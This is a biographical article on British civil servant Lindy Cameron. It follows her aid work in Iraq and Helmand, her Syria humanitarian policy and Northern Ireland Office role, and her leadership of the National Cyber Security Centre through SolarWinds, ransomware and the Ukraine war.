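# Lindy Cameron's career: international development, cyber security and diplomacy

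## Development work, Iraq and Afghanistan, 1998 to 2010

Lindy Cameron is a British civil servant and, since October 2026, Permanent Under-Secretary at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, or "the Foreign Office"). According to the FCDO's official biography, *Lindy Cameron*, the Permanent Under-Secretary runs the department and its embassies, answers for its spending, heads the Diplomatic Service and is the Foreign Secretary's most senior policy adviser. Cameron spent most of her first two decades in government working on overseas aid, much of it in countries at war, rather than as a diplomat.

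Cameron started well below Britain's senior civil service, whose four main grades are, from lowest to highest, deputy director, director, director general and permanent secretary. The Permanent Under-Secretary is the Foreign Office's permanent secretary.

Cameron comes from Belfast. According to BBC News' *Peace-building expert Lindy Cameron appointed to NI Office* (2019), her father Craig was a founding member of Corrymeela, a peace and reconciliation centre. She read modern history at Balliol College, Oxford, and then international relations at Tufts University in the United States as a Fulbright scholar. She worked as a management consultant at McKinsey until 1998.

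That year she joined the Department for International Development (DFID), the ministry that ran Britain's overseas aid from 1997 until the government merged it into the Foreign Office in 2020. DFID designed and paid for programmes in poorer countries, from infrastructure to advice for finance ministries, and a 2002 Act tied its spending to reducing poverty. She first worked as an adviser in Nigeria, Vietnam and the Balkans. Her official biography gives no dates or duties for these posts, so the record of what she did begins in Baghdad.

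### Iraq, 2004 to 2006

The fullest account of that posting is her own evidence to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the official British investigation of the war. The inquiry heard her in private in June 2010 because she had ranked below the senior civil service while in Iraq. Three colleagues appeared with her. Simon Collis and James Tansley were both former consuls general in Basra, and Tim Foy had taken over her job. She was recalling events from five years earlier and was still a government official, but she spoke in front of people who had done the same work and sometimes saw it differently.

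Cameron was deputy head of DFID's Baghdad office from January to November 2004, then head of DFID in Iraq until August 2005, with the Baghdad and Basra teams merged under her. From September 2005 to March 2006 she managed the Iraq programme from London. She received an OBE for her services in Iraq.

When Cameron arrived, the US-led Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) governed Iraq. She told the inquiry that it was hard to convey how strange it was to have thousands of foreign officials in one building, in effect running the country. On 28 June 2004 the CPA handed sovereignty to an interim Iraqi government, which had only some of the institutions it needed. It had no prime minister's office, for instance, because Saddam Hussein's state had never had one. A transitional government followed, so in about twenty months Cameron's team worked with three authorities, each of which wanted different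 things from it.

Her instructions came from DFID's interim country assistance plan, which a London team had written with a few visits to Iraq. The plan called for support for the civil service, the finance ministry, political participation and infrastructure. Most of the DFID staff working on Iraq stayed in London, partly for safety and partly because the policy debate was in Whitehall. That left a small team in Baghdad that she described as relatively junior.

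She thought individual projects were easy enough to judge because the starting point was so low, but she found it hard to measure whether they had any combined effect. Britain was the largest partner after the United States, but by her estimate it supplied only 5 per cent of the soldiers and 2 per cent of the money. That left it largely dependent on whatever strategy the CPA, and later the US government, chose.

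British officials had access to senior Americans, which most other coalition members struggled to get. Cameron could meet American counterparts who managed far larger budgets and staffs than she did. This access gave the British influence over specific questions, such as how to build up a particular ministry. In the CPA's last six months, her team also helped supervise the spending of Iraqi oil revenue and had to ask basic questions about what a programme was for, how anyone would measure it and how the contract would work. Cameron said British influence was far more tactical than strategic. DFID could be very influential with other donors, she said, but its influence with the Americans was "pretty limited, if I'm frank".

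Foy was more positive. He credited about half a dozen British consultants with securing Iraq's standby agreement with the International Monetary Fund, a step towards resolving the country's debts, and said that the UK had more influence than its size would suggest. His account fits Cameron's distinction quite well, because he added that the Americans had, to his surprise, left the finance ministry to the British. Neither Foy nor Cameron claimed to have changed American strategy where Washington had one.

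Her sharpest criticism was of the closure of the CPA's provincial offices. The CPA had kept one in every province, which she said gave it a fairly good picture of the country. At the handover the US and UK closed them, and the Americans moved to a more conventional diplomatic presence with three or four regional hubs. She said understanding of the provinces then fell "quite dramatically", because the new Iraqi government had no means of collecting such information and each coalition partner had to rely on its own contacts. Collis's evidence supports her account of the Iraqi side. Ministries in Baghdad had no working links to their own staff in the south, officials there could telephone the capital only on British equipment, and one governor of Basra had visited Baghdad once in his life. The Americans probably lost less than she implied, since Collis thought US commanders still got their information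 through military channels.

Security constrained her work more than anything else. Ideally a consultant would sit beside an Iraqi official all week and coach them through the job. Outside the Green Zone, the fortified district of central Baghdad, consultants had to vary their routes, limit their hours in any one place and give little notice of a visit. Cameron's team moved some of them inside the zone. She said the work with the prime minister's office went well, partly because the office was already there and advisers could go in every day. Once, when someone asked for DFID's advice on Najaf, the answer was that no civilian could get there. She estimated that her staff achieved at most 30 to 40 per cent of what they could have done in safe conditions.

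This is why she did not ask for more money or more people. The US had approved about $18 billion for Iraq, and a larger British budget would have made little difference. She wished instead that her staff could have got out more, and that the United Nations and the World Bank had not stayed away after the 2003 bombing of the Canal Hotel, the UN's Baghdad headquarters. DFID had put a large sum into a World Bank trust fund for infrastructure, which paid out slowly. For a time, DFID also paid someone to act as the Bank's representative.

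The bombing also made recruitment hard. Cameron remembered warning new staff that friends and family would be aggressive with them about going. The Iraq Inquiry quoted this in its final report, which also included a harsher assessment from the memoir of Sir Hilary Synnott, an earlier senior British official in Basra. Synnott called the shortage of people and expertise the civilian operation's greatest single deficiency, and blamed it on excessive caution about officials' safety and a lack of political direction from London. Cameron did not go that far, but she conceded that DFID should have put more effort into staffing Basra, where posts were harder to fill than in Baghdad.

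Cameron conceded that the British were probably too slow to see that Iraq needed a counter-insurgency strategy, not just a rapid effort to build up ministries. In early 2004, she said, the extent of the insurgency was only just becoming clear. Asked whether it had made sense to start on infrastructure before anyone had restored order, she answered that in 2004 nobody on her side expected the south to deteriorate as it did. DFID had not planned to do so much building after the CPA closed, but it returned to this work because American projects were slow and there was a need to show visible progress.

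DFID's relations with the British army were poor throughout. Foy said that many soldiers believed DFID had been dragged into Iraq and was hiding behind its development goals and its Act of Parliament. Cameron traced this to the argument over the war among Cabinet ministers in 2003, which the military took to reflect the private opinion of everyone in the department. She got on well with individual generals, but said that persuading them one at a time was never going to achieve much.

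### The argument over provincial teams

In October 2005, about a year after closing the provincial offices, the Americans asked for new ones in every province of Iraq, called Provincial Reconstruction Teams (PRTs). These were joint civilian and military units that supported government and rebuilding. The model came from Afghanistan, as did its chief advocate, the US ambassador Zalmay Khalilzad.

Cameron was by then in London, but spent that Christmas back in Basra helping to write the British response. She objected that the CPA's offices had looked a good deal like PRTs, and the coalition could easily have converted them at the time. Instead it had closed them and spent over a year persuading Iraqis that their own government was in the lead, and putting foreign teams in the provinces risked undoing that. She also thought the design suited a poorer and much weaker state than Iraq. Tansley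 recalled that British commanders also worried that each new team would need soldiers to guard it, which would tie troops to provinces they hoped to leave.

The Americans made clear that if the British did not set the teams up, they would. The compromise was a single PRT in Basra, costing £15 million, that would reach out to three neighbouring provinces without opening offices in them. Foy called it a wonderful bit of sleight of hand, and he and Tansley both judged the effect positive because it brought British, American and Danish work together. Cameron was less enthusiastic, acknowledging an improvement but saying that officials had spent more time fending off bad ideas than thinking about what Basra needed.

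### Kabul and the Cabinet Office, 2006 to 2009

Her first Afghan posting is less well documented, and accounts differ on her rank. The FCDO says she moved on from her adviser posts "to run DFID's offices in Baghdad and Kabul". BBC News gives her the lower title of deputy director of DFID Afghanistan, in 2006-07. Deputy director is the better description, because the BBC gives dates, while the FCDO covers two postings in one phrase and omits her ten months as a deputy in Baghdad. The BBC may have been reporting her civil service grade rather than her position in the office, in which case the two accounts could both be true.

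After that tour she took the military's senior staff course, the Higher Command and Staff Course at Shrivenham. She thought such joint training did more than personal friendships to repair DFID's standing with the armed forces.

In 2007 she went on secondment to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business for the prime minister. The FCDO says she was there "during the financial crisis", and according to other accounts she worked on trade and development in Africa. Neither the FCDO nor these accounts describe it as a national security job.

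### Helmand, 2009 to 2010

In 2009 Cameron took over the Provincial Reconstruction Team in Helmand, the southern Afghan province where most British troops were fighting. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Request* (2017) lists four heads before her, all from the Foreign Office, so she was the first from DFID. During the posting she worked for the Foreign Office, with DFID as her parent department.

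Cameron had opposed PRTs in Iraq but now ran one in Helmand. The two positions do not really conflict, because her complaint in 2005 was about moving a design from one country to another, and she warned the inquiry against generalising in either direction. Her worry about foreigners crowding out a government that was supposed to be in charge is harder to reconcile with the role, because it applied to Helmand too. Much of what she did there was an attempt to address it by working through the provincial governor, Gulab Mangal.

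She described the set-up at a briefing in Brussels in October 2010, which NATO transcribed. About 100 staff, more than 60 of them civilians, worked in Lashkar Gah, the provincial capital. They covered health, education, engineering, policing, justice, counter-narcotics and local government. The full team numbered about 300 and came from Britain, the United States, Denmark and Estonia. Most of those outside Lashkar Gah served in district stabilisation teams, mixed civilian and military groups that advised Afghan officials, managed local projects and reported to her. She said there were teams in nine of Helmand's fourteen districts, but the British government's *Improved governance in Helmand*, published the same week, lists ten teams and some 200 staff.

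The elected councils were the most original part of the work. Afghan law provided for district councils, but nobody had ever elected one, partly because the district boundaries were in dispute. Under the Afghan Social Outreach Programme, the PRT helped the government devise a two-stage method. Elders first met in a shura, a traditional assembly, to nominate candidates, and a secret ballot then decided the result, so that people could choose freely at the final stage. One shura drew 1,200 elders. The councils were meant to give district governors a body to answer to besides their own few staff. Mangal had meanwhile begun to fill the governors' posts through advertisements and civil service selection instead of patronage.

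The main programme against opium was Mangal's "food zone", then in its third year. Farmers who registered and promised not to grow poppy received seed and fertiliser for other crops. It is unclear how many took part. Cameron told reporters at the Pentagon by video a week earlier that 40,000 farmers should benefit that year, according to *Helmand province sees improvements* (Pellerin, 2010). The NATO transcript gives 4,800, which may be 48,000 with a zero missing, but that is a guess. If Helmand's poppy growers had plots of average Afghan size, the province had roughly 130,000 poppy-growing households. 40,000 farmers would equal nearly a third of that number, and 4,800 less than 4 per cent.

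Her account was cautiously optimistic overall. In July 2009 she had seen British troops holding a cordon around the centre of Nad Ali district so that a shura could meet. Fifteen months later their base had become a school, the bazaar was thriving and government departments had offices there. Lashkar Gah had a civilian airport, with flights to Kabul for $60. On the day of the September 2010 parliamentary election, no shots were fired within six kilometres of the town, though she told the Pentagon press there had been many small incidents elsewhere. She said poppy growing had fallen by a third two years before and by 7 per cent that year, and she called the food zone programme effective.

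### How the claims hold up

Poppy is the easiest of these to check, because the United Nations surveyed it every year. The figures in the *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2010* (2010), from the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), match hers but give less support to her explanation.

| Harvest | Poppy in Helmand (hectares) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 102,770 | +48% |
| 2008 | 103,590 | +1% |
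| 2009 | 69,833 | −33% |
| 2010 | 65,045 | −7% |

The big fall in Helmand's poppy cultivation came in the 2009 harvest, before she took the job. It coincided with the food zone's first season, but also with major military operations and the lowest opium prices in a decade, according to NECN's *UN: Afghani opium production drops* (2009). UNODC judged the 2010 fall, the only one during her tenure, "statistically not significant". Neighbouring Kandahar added about 6,000 hectares that year, more than Helmand lost. Helmand was still growing well over twice as much poppy as in 2005, the year before the British-led team arrived.

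National opium output fell by 48 per cent in 2010, but UNODC attributed this to a plant disease that struck Helmand and Kandahar after flowering. The shortage raised the price of dry opium from $64 to $169 a kilogram. A hectare of poppy had earned a farmer three times as much as a hectare of wheat in 2009, and in 2010 it earned more than six times as much, so offers of seed and fertiliser had to compete with higher returns from poppy. UN News' *Afghan opium production nearly halved, UN report finds* (2010) reported that Yury Fedotov, the head of UNODC, warned against "false optimism" when he released the survey.

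Her claims about government are harder to test, and most of the people who endorsed them had a stake in the result. She told the Iraq Inquiry that most of the people her team dealt with, including Americans, considered it the best PRT in Afghanistan. She told NATO that a researcher from an independent unit in Kabul, whom she did not name, had made 50 visits to district governments around the country and rated Nad Ali's the most effective. Mangal was still making the same case in 2012. In the Pentagon's *DOD News Briefing with Maj. Gen. Gurganus and Gov. Mangal*, he recalled that enemies had surrounded Lashkar Gah in 2008, which was plainly no longer the case. But thousands of US Marines had arrived in the meantime, and Cameron gave the soldiers much of the credit for pushing back the insurgency, so no one can separate her civilians' achievements from the effect of the troops.

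Foy, who had also served in Helmand, gave the inquiry a more sceptical view. He thought the work in Afghanistan relied on the same belief that had failed in Iraq, that development would win people's consent and lead to peace despite the underlying political and tribal conflict. He argued that improvements do little to stabilise a place if people think outsiders brought them. But he thought civilian and military planning in Helmand had become far better than in Basra, and Cameron agreed.

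Watching the 2010 election from the provincial coordination centre, Cameron realised that little would change if she walked out. She predicted that in five years' time Helmand's governor and security chiefs would run the next parliamentary election without foreign support. In 2016, according to a Pentagon briefer, NATO still kept a command in the province to train and advise the Afghan army corps there. The Taliban seized power nationally in August 2021, ending the government that her councils and district governors were meant to strengthen. That collapse counts against her belief that local government in Helmand had become resilient enough to last, though one official's year in one province did not cause it, and it does not disprove the existence of the schools and markets of 2010.

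Poppy growing also continued after the PRT ended. By the time the Taliban banned the crop in April 2022, Afghanistan had about 232,000 hectares of it, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026), nearly double the 2010 area. The Taliban enforced the ban thoroughly in Helmand, as the Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Fourth Year of the Opium Ban* describes. Coercion cut the crop much further than seed and fertiliser had, but the Taliban provided nothing to replace it. In BBC News' *Afghan opium crop plummets after Taliban ban*, one Helmand farmer described a choice between prison and destitution. In 2026 the national area rose again, from about 10,000 hectares to more than 43,000. Most of that was in the north-east, not Helmand, but farmers told Bjelica (2026), in *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, about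 debt, failed crops and the lack of anything else worth growing.

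## Senior posts in London and Belfast, 2011 to 2020

Cameron spent the decade after Helmand in senior posts in the UK. The short biographies give little detail about the first five years. The FCDO says she "led DFID humanitarian, conflict and Middle East policy after the Arab Spring", the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, and headed the Stabilisation Unit, but it gives no dates for either job.

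The International Development Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) lists Cameron on 8 May 2014 as DFID's Director, Middle East, Humanitarian and Conflict. In the International Development Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), she named three jobs she had held during the Syrian war, which began in 2011: deputy director for the Middle East and North Africa, director for the same region, and director of the Stabilisation Unit. She was an acting director general by February 2016, so she held all three within about five years. She may not have listed them in order, and it is unclear exactly when she ran the unit.

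DFID, the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office shared the Stabilisation Unit. It grew out of a team the government had set up in 2003 to help the three work together in Iraq, where Cameron had seen how badly they could get on. In May 2011, while fighting continued in Libya, a British-led team of specialists in policing, infrastructure and public services went there to identify what might hinder the country's recovery, and wrote a report for the United Nations. Brecknell (2011), a journalist at *Civil Service World*, described the deployment as the first of its kind.

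That year a new government strategy extended the unit's work beyond the aftermath of wars to preventing conflict and responding to crises. In 2015 the unit passed from the three departments to the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers. A later director, Mark Bryson-Richardson, told Brecknell that it supported other departments' teams and did not take over from them. It also recruited and trained civilian experts to send abroad, according to its *2018-19 Annual Review against Business Plan Outcomes*.

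### Syria

Cameron told MPs in 2018 that when the war in Syria began, DFID had no staff, partners or local knowledge there, and that the British embassy closed in 2012. At first the department sent its money through large UN agencies. She recalled that only three or four foreign charities were working from Damascus, and the Syrian government put pressure on the UN agencies there.

By the 2014 hearing DFID was changing its approach. Alan Duncan, the minister who led the evidence, said about half of British aid inside Syria would go to organisations bringing it in from neighbouring countries. The MP Hugh Bayley asked whether smaller organisations might get more food through but feed fewer of the people who needed it. Cameron replied that the policy was to reach those in greatest need, which was not the same as reaching the most people. She said the UN's World Food Programme had fed a record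 4.1 million people the month before, but fewer than a tenth of the 3.5 million who were hardest to reach had received any aid recently. She also said that 242,000 people in besieged areas were getting very little.

She also spoke about refugee children in Lebanon and Jordan. Many families had left home expecting their children to miss perhaps one school year, but some children had missed three. Younger ones could pick up the English or French that Lebanese schools use, but teenagers who had always learned in Arabic needed another way to finish their education and gain qualifications.

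The change to cross-border aid is the best evidence of British influence in this period. Cameron said in 2018 that other donors had followed Britain, partly because it had built partnerships they could use. She had an interest in saying so, but Sandrine Tiller of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that takes no British government money, had told MPs in 2016 that DFID had pushed the UN system to work across the border. Neither of them credited Cameron personally, though she was DFID's director for the region when it made the change.

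### Director general for country programmes

Cameron was acting director general for country programmes by February 2016 and held the post until 2019. According to BBC News, she oversaw DFID's programmes in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the UK's Overseas Territories. The job must have been wider than that, because she was still responsible for Syria in 2018. She held a quarterly meeting to compare the big emergencies and check whether any had too much money and too few people, or the reverse. She said experienced humanitarian advisers were always among her scarcest resources.

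DFID spent £1.4 billion of its £9.4 billion budget on humanitarian aid in 2014-15 and had responded to more than 30 crises since 2011, according to the UK Parliament's *DFID's management of crises inquiry*. It had reached 17 million people with humanitarian help since 2015, according to its annual report for 2016-17. That figure covers the whole department, and Cameron did not make most of the decisions behind it.

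The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending is value for money, ran the inquiry. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) records the hearing on 10 February that year, where Cameron appeared with Mark Lowcock, DFID's permanent secretary, and Joy Hutcheon, another director general. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, had written a largely favourable report on how DFID handled crises, so MPs concentrated on the weak points.

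Staffing was the main issue. DFID had moved people from other work to fight Ebola in Sierra Leone. The MP Stephen Phillips put the total at 252 people from across government, including about 150 from DFID. Lowcock said the government's main development commitments had not suffered, but he could not say what other work had, and he thought finding out would not be worth it. Sir Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, replied that a few intelligent questions would be enough. MPs also asked why it had taken nine months to fill a senior post in Lebanon.

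Cameron took most of the questions about working in countries where DFID had no office. Phillips asked whether DFID's plans for emergency teams were written down. She said they were in the contract with the supplier of emergency staff, which had to provide a team leader and the right specialists for each disaster. DFID could draw on the Stabilisation Unit's list for people with security clearance. She did not want the plans to be too fixed, because a roster built around the last crisis might not suit the next.

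She said DFID could use Britain's embassies, which exist in almost every country, as a base. This worked in Jordan and Lebanon, where DFID staff joined the ambassadors' teams. It did not help inside Syria, where DFID relied on other organisations and managed much of the work from London. An embassy also does not provide everything an aid office would. Ben Webster of the British Red Cross told the committee that the auditors had found DFID slow to understand the situation and build relationships in places where it had no office.

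Cameron was less critical of the UN than Tiller, who complained of costly turf wars between its agencies. She thought its response to natural disasters had improved markedly between the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the Philippines typhoon of 2013. She said only UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, could have helped Jordan on the scale of the Zaatari camp. But she agreed that each agency had more reason to pursue its own success than that of the whole effort, and said DFID had centralised some of its funding to reward agencies for working together.

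The Public Accounts Committee's *DFID must use influence to help change international humanitarian system* (April 2016) says DFID was "doing a good job" but lacked "a full and clear understanding of what constitutes success". It also finds that the department did not properly understand what happened to planned work when staff left that work for an emergency.

### The review of aid to Syria

In 2018 the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the watchdog for British aid, made this criticism in more detail after reviewing the humanitarian response in Syria. Britain had by then committed nearly £1 billion to that response. Cameron appeared before MPs beside ICAI's head, Alison Evans, answering partly for decisions made during her own years as deputy director and director.

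ICAI thought DFID had been unprepared for a long war, with too few staff in the region early on and relatively junior people in some difficult jobs. Cameron agreed that the work became easier once more staff moved to the region. She said it had not been obvious where to put them, since aid organisations were spreading out across Amman, Beirut, Istanbul and Gaziantep. But she rejected any suggestion that DFID had expected the war to end soon, saying she had never worked in a conflict she thought would end quickly.

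Her 2014 evidence gives ICAI's criticism some support. Three years into the war, after peace talks had stalled, she told MPs that many of DFID's priorities were only then moving from short-term to longer-term approaches. The department had been planning for short periods, though it may not have expected a quick peace.

They disagreed most about checking where the aid went. British staff could not enter Syria, so DFID paid independent monitors to visit projects. The visits lasted a day, went only to places that the aid organisations considered suitable, and until recently had covered only opposition areas. Cameron said DFID did more of this monitoring in Somalia and Yemen, where it used a wider range of partners, but that in Syria it worked almost entirely through large organisations it already trusted. She added that monitoring was expensive. Evans replied that DFID needed it, given the amount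 of money involved and the results it was claiming. Cameron then said the real choice was whether DFID should run the checks or require its partners to build them into their own systems, and accepted that DFID should do things differently in the next phase.

Evans had the stronger argument. In 2016 Cameron had told the Public Accounts Committee that DFID reviewed its Syrian projects every year and concentrated on partners with "demonstrated results". With so little independent checking, DFID must have relied heavily on what those partners reported about themselves.

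DFID did much better on fraud. Evans said there had been a marked improvement since ICAI's earlier review, and that every partner her team spoke to knew fraud was the department's chief concern. Protection from sexual abuse had received much less attention. The UN's population agency had reported that widows and divorced women in Syria were at particular risk of demands for sex in exchange for aid, yet none of DFID's screening or monitoring tools specifically addressed this risk. Cameron listed guidance from the previous five years and the stricter standards DFID had introduced in 2018, but did not explain why the earlier tools had omitted the risk. When MPs asked why a basic reporting form had taken two years to develop, she said she did not know the exact history and offered to write to them.

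She readily accepted that DFID had shared lessons better within its Syria team than with others. She said the team dealing with the Rohingya refugee crisis in Bangladesh had planned from early on for a long emergency. She also credited the Iraq Inquiry, to which she had given evidence eight years earlier, with making officials across the national security departments think harder about how events might unfold.

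### Her view of aid

Cameron spent most of her time in front of MPs on emergencies, but Lowcock put them at only about 15 per cent of DFID's business. She discussed the department's other work at an Oxford University conference on African economies in 2017. Witte reports in *The future of donor agencies in Africa* that she expected DFID to concentrate on Africa, particularly its fragile states, because Asia was doing well. She hoped it would provide less basic assistance and more strategic advice and support for private business, where she thought money could often achieve more.

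A student asked whether anything a government did could make donors withdraw. Cameron said almost every government DFID worked with was difficult in some way, and that the department had no minimum standard for them to meet. Many of these countries did not depend entirely on aid, so threatening to withdraw it all would have limited influence, and actually doing so would mostly hurt the poorest. Donors therefore tried to give governments better incentives. This resembles her approach to the UN agencies. In Syria, however, DFID did suspend aid where armed groups or local councils interfered with it.

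The Gazette's *Order of the Bath* (2019), published on 28 December, announced her appointment as a Companion of the Order of the Bath (CB) for services to international development. She had left DFID by then.

### The Northern Ireland Office

Cameron became director general of the Northern Ireland Office (NIO) in June 2019 (Trendall, 2020, *Former DfID and FCO official Lindy Cameron to lead National Cyber Security*). The NIO is the government department responsible for Northern Ireland's affairs at Westminster. BBC News reported that she would be second in command to its permanent secretary, Sir Jonathan Stephens. The NIO was far smaller than DFID, with 157 staff in London and Belfast a year earlier.

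Northern Ireland had been without a devolved government since January 2017. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 requires unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, to govern together. The main party on each side, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin, had fallen out, and civil servants were running public services without ministers. Brexit had also strained relations between the parties and between London and Dublin.

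A member of the House of Lords asked what the business case was for a new director general and who had approved it. The Northern Ireland Office answered that the appointment would support the Secretary of State and the permanent secretary at "a challenging time for Northern Ireland and the wider UK". The Cabinet Secretary and a committee of senior civil servants had approved it. A second question was whether the appointment was a Foreign Office initiative and whether ministers had discussed it with the Irish government. It included a complaint that an answer of 27 June had avoided the point. The Northern Ireland Office said no to both and called it a routine civil service appointment. It also promised to place an unredacted job description in the Lords library.

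The replies addressed the suspicion about the Foreign Office but barely explained why the NIO needed a director general. Stephens gave a better explanation the following year, though he was not talking about Cameron's post. In the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), he said the office had needed to grow significantly since 2010, partly because of Brexit and partly because the Northern Irish institutions needed so much support.

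In January 2020, the parties agreed to restore devolved government at Stormont. Julian Smith, then Northern Ireland Secretary, told the committee that public anger was a major reason for the agreement. More than 300,000 people were on health waiting lists, nurses had gone on strike, and established parties had lost seats in the December 2019 general election. Smith also thought the parties' trust in him and Simon Coveney, Ireland's deputy prime minister, had mattered.

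The public record does not show what part Cameron played. Smith opened his evidence by naming Stephens and his own adviser, Lilah Howson-Smith, as key to the agreement, and thanked other civil servants as a group. Stephens was about to retire, and the government named his successor in *Appointment of Permanent Secretary at the Northern Ireland Office* on 7 January, during the talks. Cameron probably helped keep the office running through the change, but this is only an inference from her rank.

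The agreement allowed more time for talks before a dispute could bring the government down. Ian Paisley, a DUP member of the committee, asked Smith whether such safeguards were just a sticking plaster. In February 2022, sixteen months after Cameron left for the National Cyber Security Centre, the DUP pulled out over post-Brexit trade rules, and Northern Ireland went without a devolved government for another two years.

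## Chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, 2020 to 2024

In October 2020 Cameron left the Northern Ireland Office to run the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cyber security. The centre advises organisations and the public on protecting their computers, helps the victims of serious attacks and warns of new threats. It is not a regulator, so it cannot make anyone follow its advice. It is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that intercepts communications, so it can draw on secret information about attackers. Its chief executive is a director general, the rank Cameron already held, and reports to GCHQ's director.

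Cameron succeeded Ciaran Martin, who had set up the centre in 2016 and left at the end of August 2020 for a post at Oxford University. None of her previous jobs had been about computers. When the NCSC (2020) announced her appointment, GCHQ's director, Jeremy Fleming, gave only her mix of experience in government, overseas and in security policy as the reason. The announcement also said that she had overseen £4 billion a year and more than thirty country offices at DFID.

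The choice makes more sense given the duties of the job, which were to oversee the response to hundreds of incidents a year, make essential services harder to attack and explain cyber security to ministers and the public. The centre had engineers for the technical work, and Martin had also been a policy official. In a 2022 interview quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC CEO Lindy Cameron to step down in 2024*, Cameron said the theme of her career was "crisis leadership".

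### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

Cameron's first big incident, the SolarWinds hack, became public in December 2020. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software lets IT departments monitor and manage the machines on their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into SolarWinds and hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which customers installed because they trusted the supplier. Orion needs wide access to a network, so the intruders gained privileged access too. The code then contacted the attackers over the internet for instructions, and they chose which customers to exploit further.

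In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2021, Chatham House*, Cameron (2021) looked back on her first year and said the attack had affected thousands of installations, although the SVR seemed mainly interested in the US government. She said a customer's Orion installation should never have been able to connect directly to the internet, and that the attack was irrelevant to any network where it could not. The malicious code would still have been there, but it could not have received commands or sent anything out.

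This was sound advice, but it left thousands of customers to make up for one supplier's failure. She accepted that small businesses would find such defences harder to build. She also wanted customers to demand better security from their suppliers. The NCSC had just announced that it would stop certifying products such as routers against a checklist and look more at how manufacturers designed and built them.

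The next incident, in early 2021, involved Exchange, the Microsoft software that many organisations use to run their own email. A Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft called Hafnium was exploiting a flaw in it. Once Microsoft had identified the problem and was preparing a repair, other attackers began exploiting it too, and the damage became much more widespread. Many customers were harmed because they installed the update too late. Cameron said the response was particularly difficult because attackers could easily work out which servers were vulnerable. In November 2021 the NCSC and its American and Australian counterparts were still warning about an Iranian-backed group that used Exchange flaws.

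### Ransomware, boards and China

Cameron gave that first-year speech at Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute, on 11 October 2021. She said ransomware was the most immediate danger to British organisations, from the largest companies to schools and local councils. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment. It had disrupted Irish hospital appointments for months, delayed property purchases in the London borough of Hackney and caused fuel shortages on the American east coast after an attack on the Colonial Pipeline company.

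Victims with good backups could restore their files without paying, so criminal gangs also began to copy data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Cameron argued that paying encouraged the gangs and did not guarantee that victims would get their data back. In 2022 she and John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, wrote to lawyers' professional bodies because ransom payments were rising. They warned that paying a ransom would not reduce any fine for losing personal data.

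Cameron believed that basic precautions could prevent the vast majority of high-profile incidents, and her argument about boards followed from this. If the precautions were known and free to look up, whoever decided what to spend money on was responsible for the failure. She said no chief executive would get away with ignoring legal risk just because the company had a general counsel, and that cyber risk should be no different. She asked leaders whether they had rehearsed an attack, and whether those who might consider paying a ransom were spending enough to avoid having to.

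Cameron was more worried about China than Russia in the long run. Russia was the most acute threat at the time, and she said that criminals in Russia and neighbouring countries carried out most of the devastating ransomware attacks on Britain. But she thought China's development over the next decade would "probably be the biggest single driver of our future cyber security". Part of her argument was that China had more than 1.4 billion consumers behind a heavily protected internet, and that what they bought would influence the technology everyone else used. China's government also wanted a say in international technical standards, and she thought it would favour surveillance over privacy. She expected the world to end up with several competing sets of technology, each with different security weaknesses.

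She put this more strongly at the NCSC's annual conference in Belfast in April 2023. According to Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023), she said China was aiming for technological supremacy, not just parity, and might become the predominant power in cyberspace if others failed to keep pace. She also pointed to a Chinese law that requires security researchers to tell Beijing about software flaws before they tell anyone else. She said some listeners might find the warning far-fetched, but she wanted them to take it seriously.

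### The war in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the largest event of her time at the NCSC. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) describes the cyber attacks that preceded it. A month before the invasion, Russian military intelligence used data-wiping software against the Ukrainian government. It then flooded government websites with traffic to knock them offline. About an hour before the invasion, Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat to disrupt Ukrainian military communications, which also affected ordinary customers elsewhere in Europe.

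The NCSC had published guidance on 17 January telling British organisations how to prepare for a heightened threat. It also worked with the Foreign Office on a plan to strengthen Ukraine's defences. In her foreword to NCSC (2022), a shorter version of the review, Cameron called these efforts "critical in protecting the Ukrainians".

Russian cyber attacks achieved less than most experts had expected, but it is hard to say how much Britain contributed to this. Ukraine had been building its defences since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and it had help from technology companies and other governments. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) adds possible reasons on the Russian side, including poor coordination between military units, reluctance to use up the best tools and the invaders' own reliance on Ukrainian networks. Cameron gave most of the credit to Ukraine and a broad group of supporters.

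In April 2023 the NCSC warned that the war had also produced a new kind of attacker, groups that sympathised with Russia but did not necessarily take orders from it. Most of them defaced websites or knocked them offline, but some said they wanted to damage essential services in the West. The NCSC thought some of these groups were probably more willing to take risks than state hackers, and might tamper with systems they did not understand.

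### Active Cyber Defence and the incident counts

Much of the NCSC's work for the general public was automated. Active Cyber Defence, which it had launched in 2016 to protect government bodies, is a set of free services that block or remove common attacks in bulk. Cameron, quoting her colleague Ian Levy, said the aim was to make sure that "the dumb stuff doesn't work anymore" and attackers had to try much harder.

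The best-known service lets people forward suspicious emails to the NCSC, which checks them and gets malicious web addresses taken down. By October 2021 it had received 7.7 million reports and removed 119,000 addresses. By August 2022 the totals were 13.7 million and 174,000. These figures show that the public used the service, but they don't measure how much fraud it prevented, because many people may report the same email and criminals can set up new addresses.

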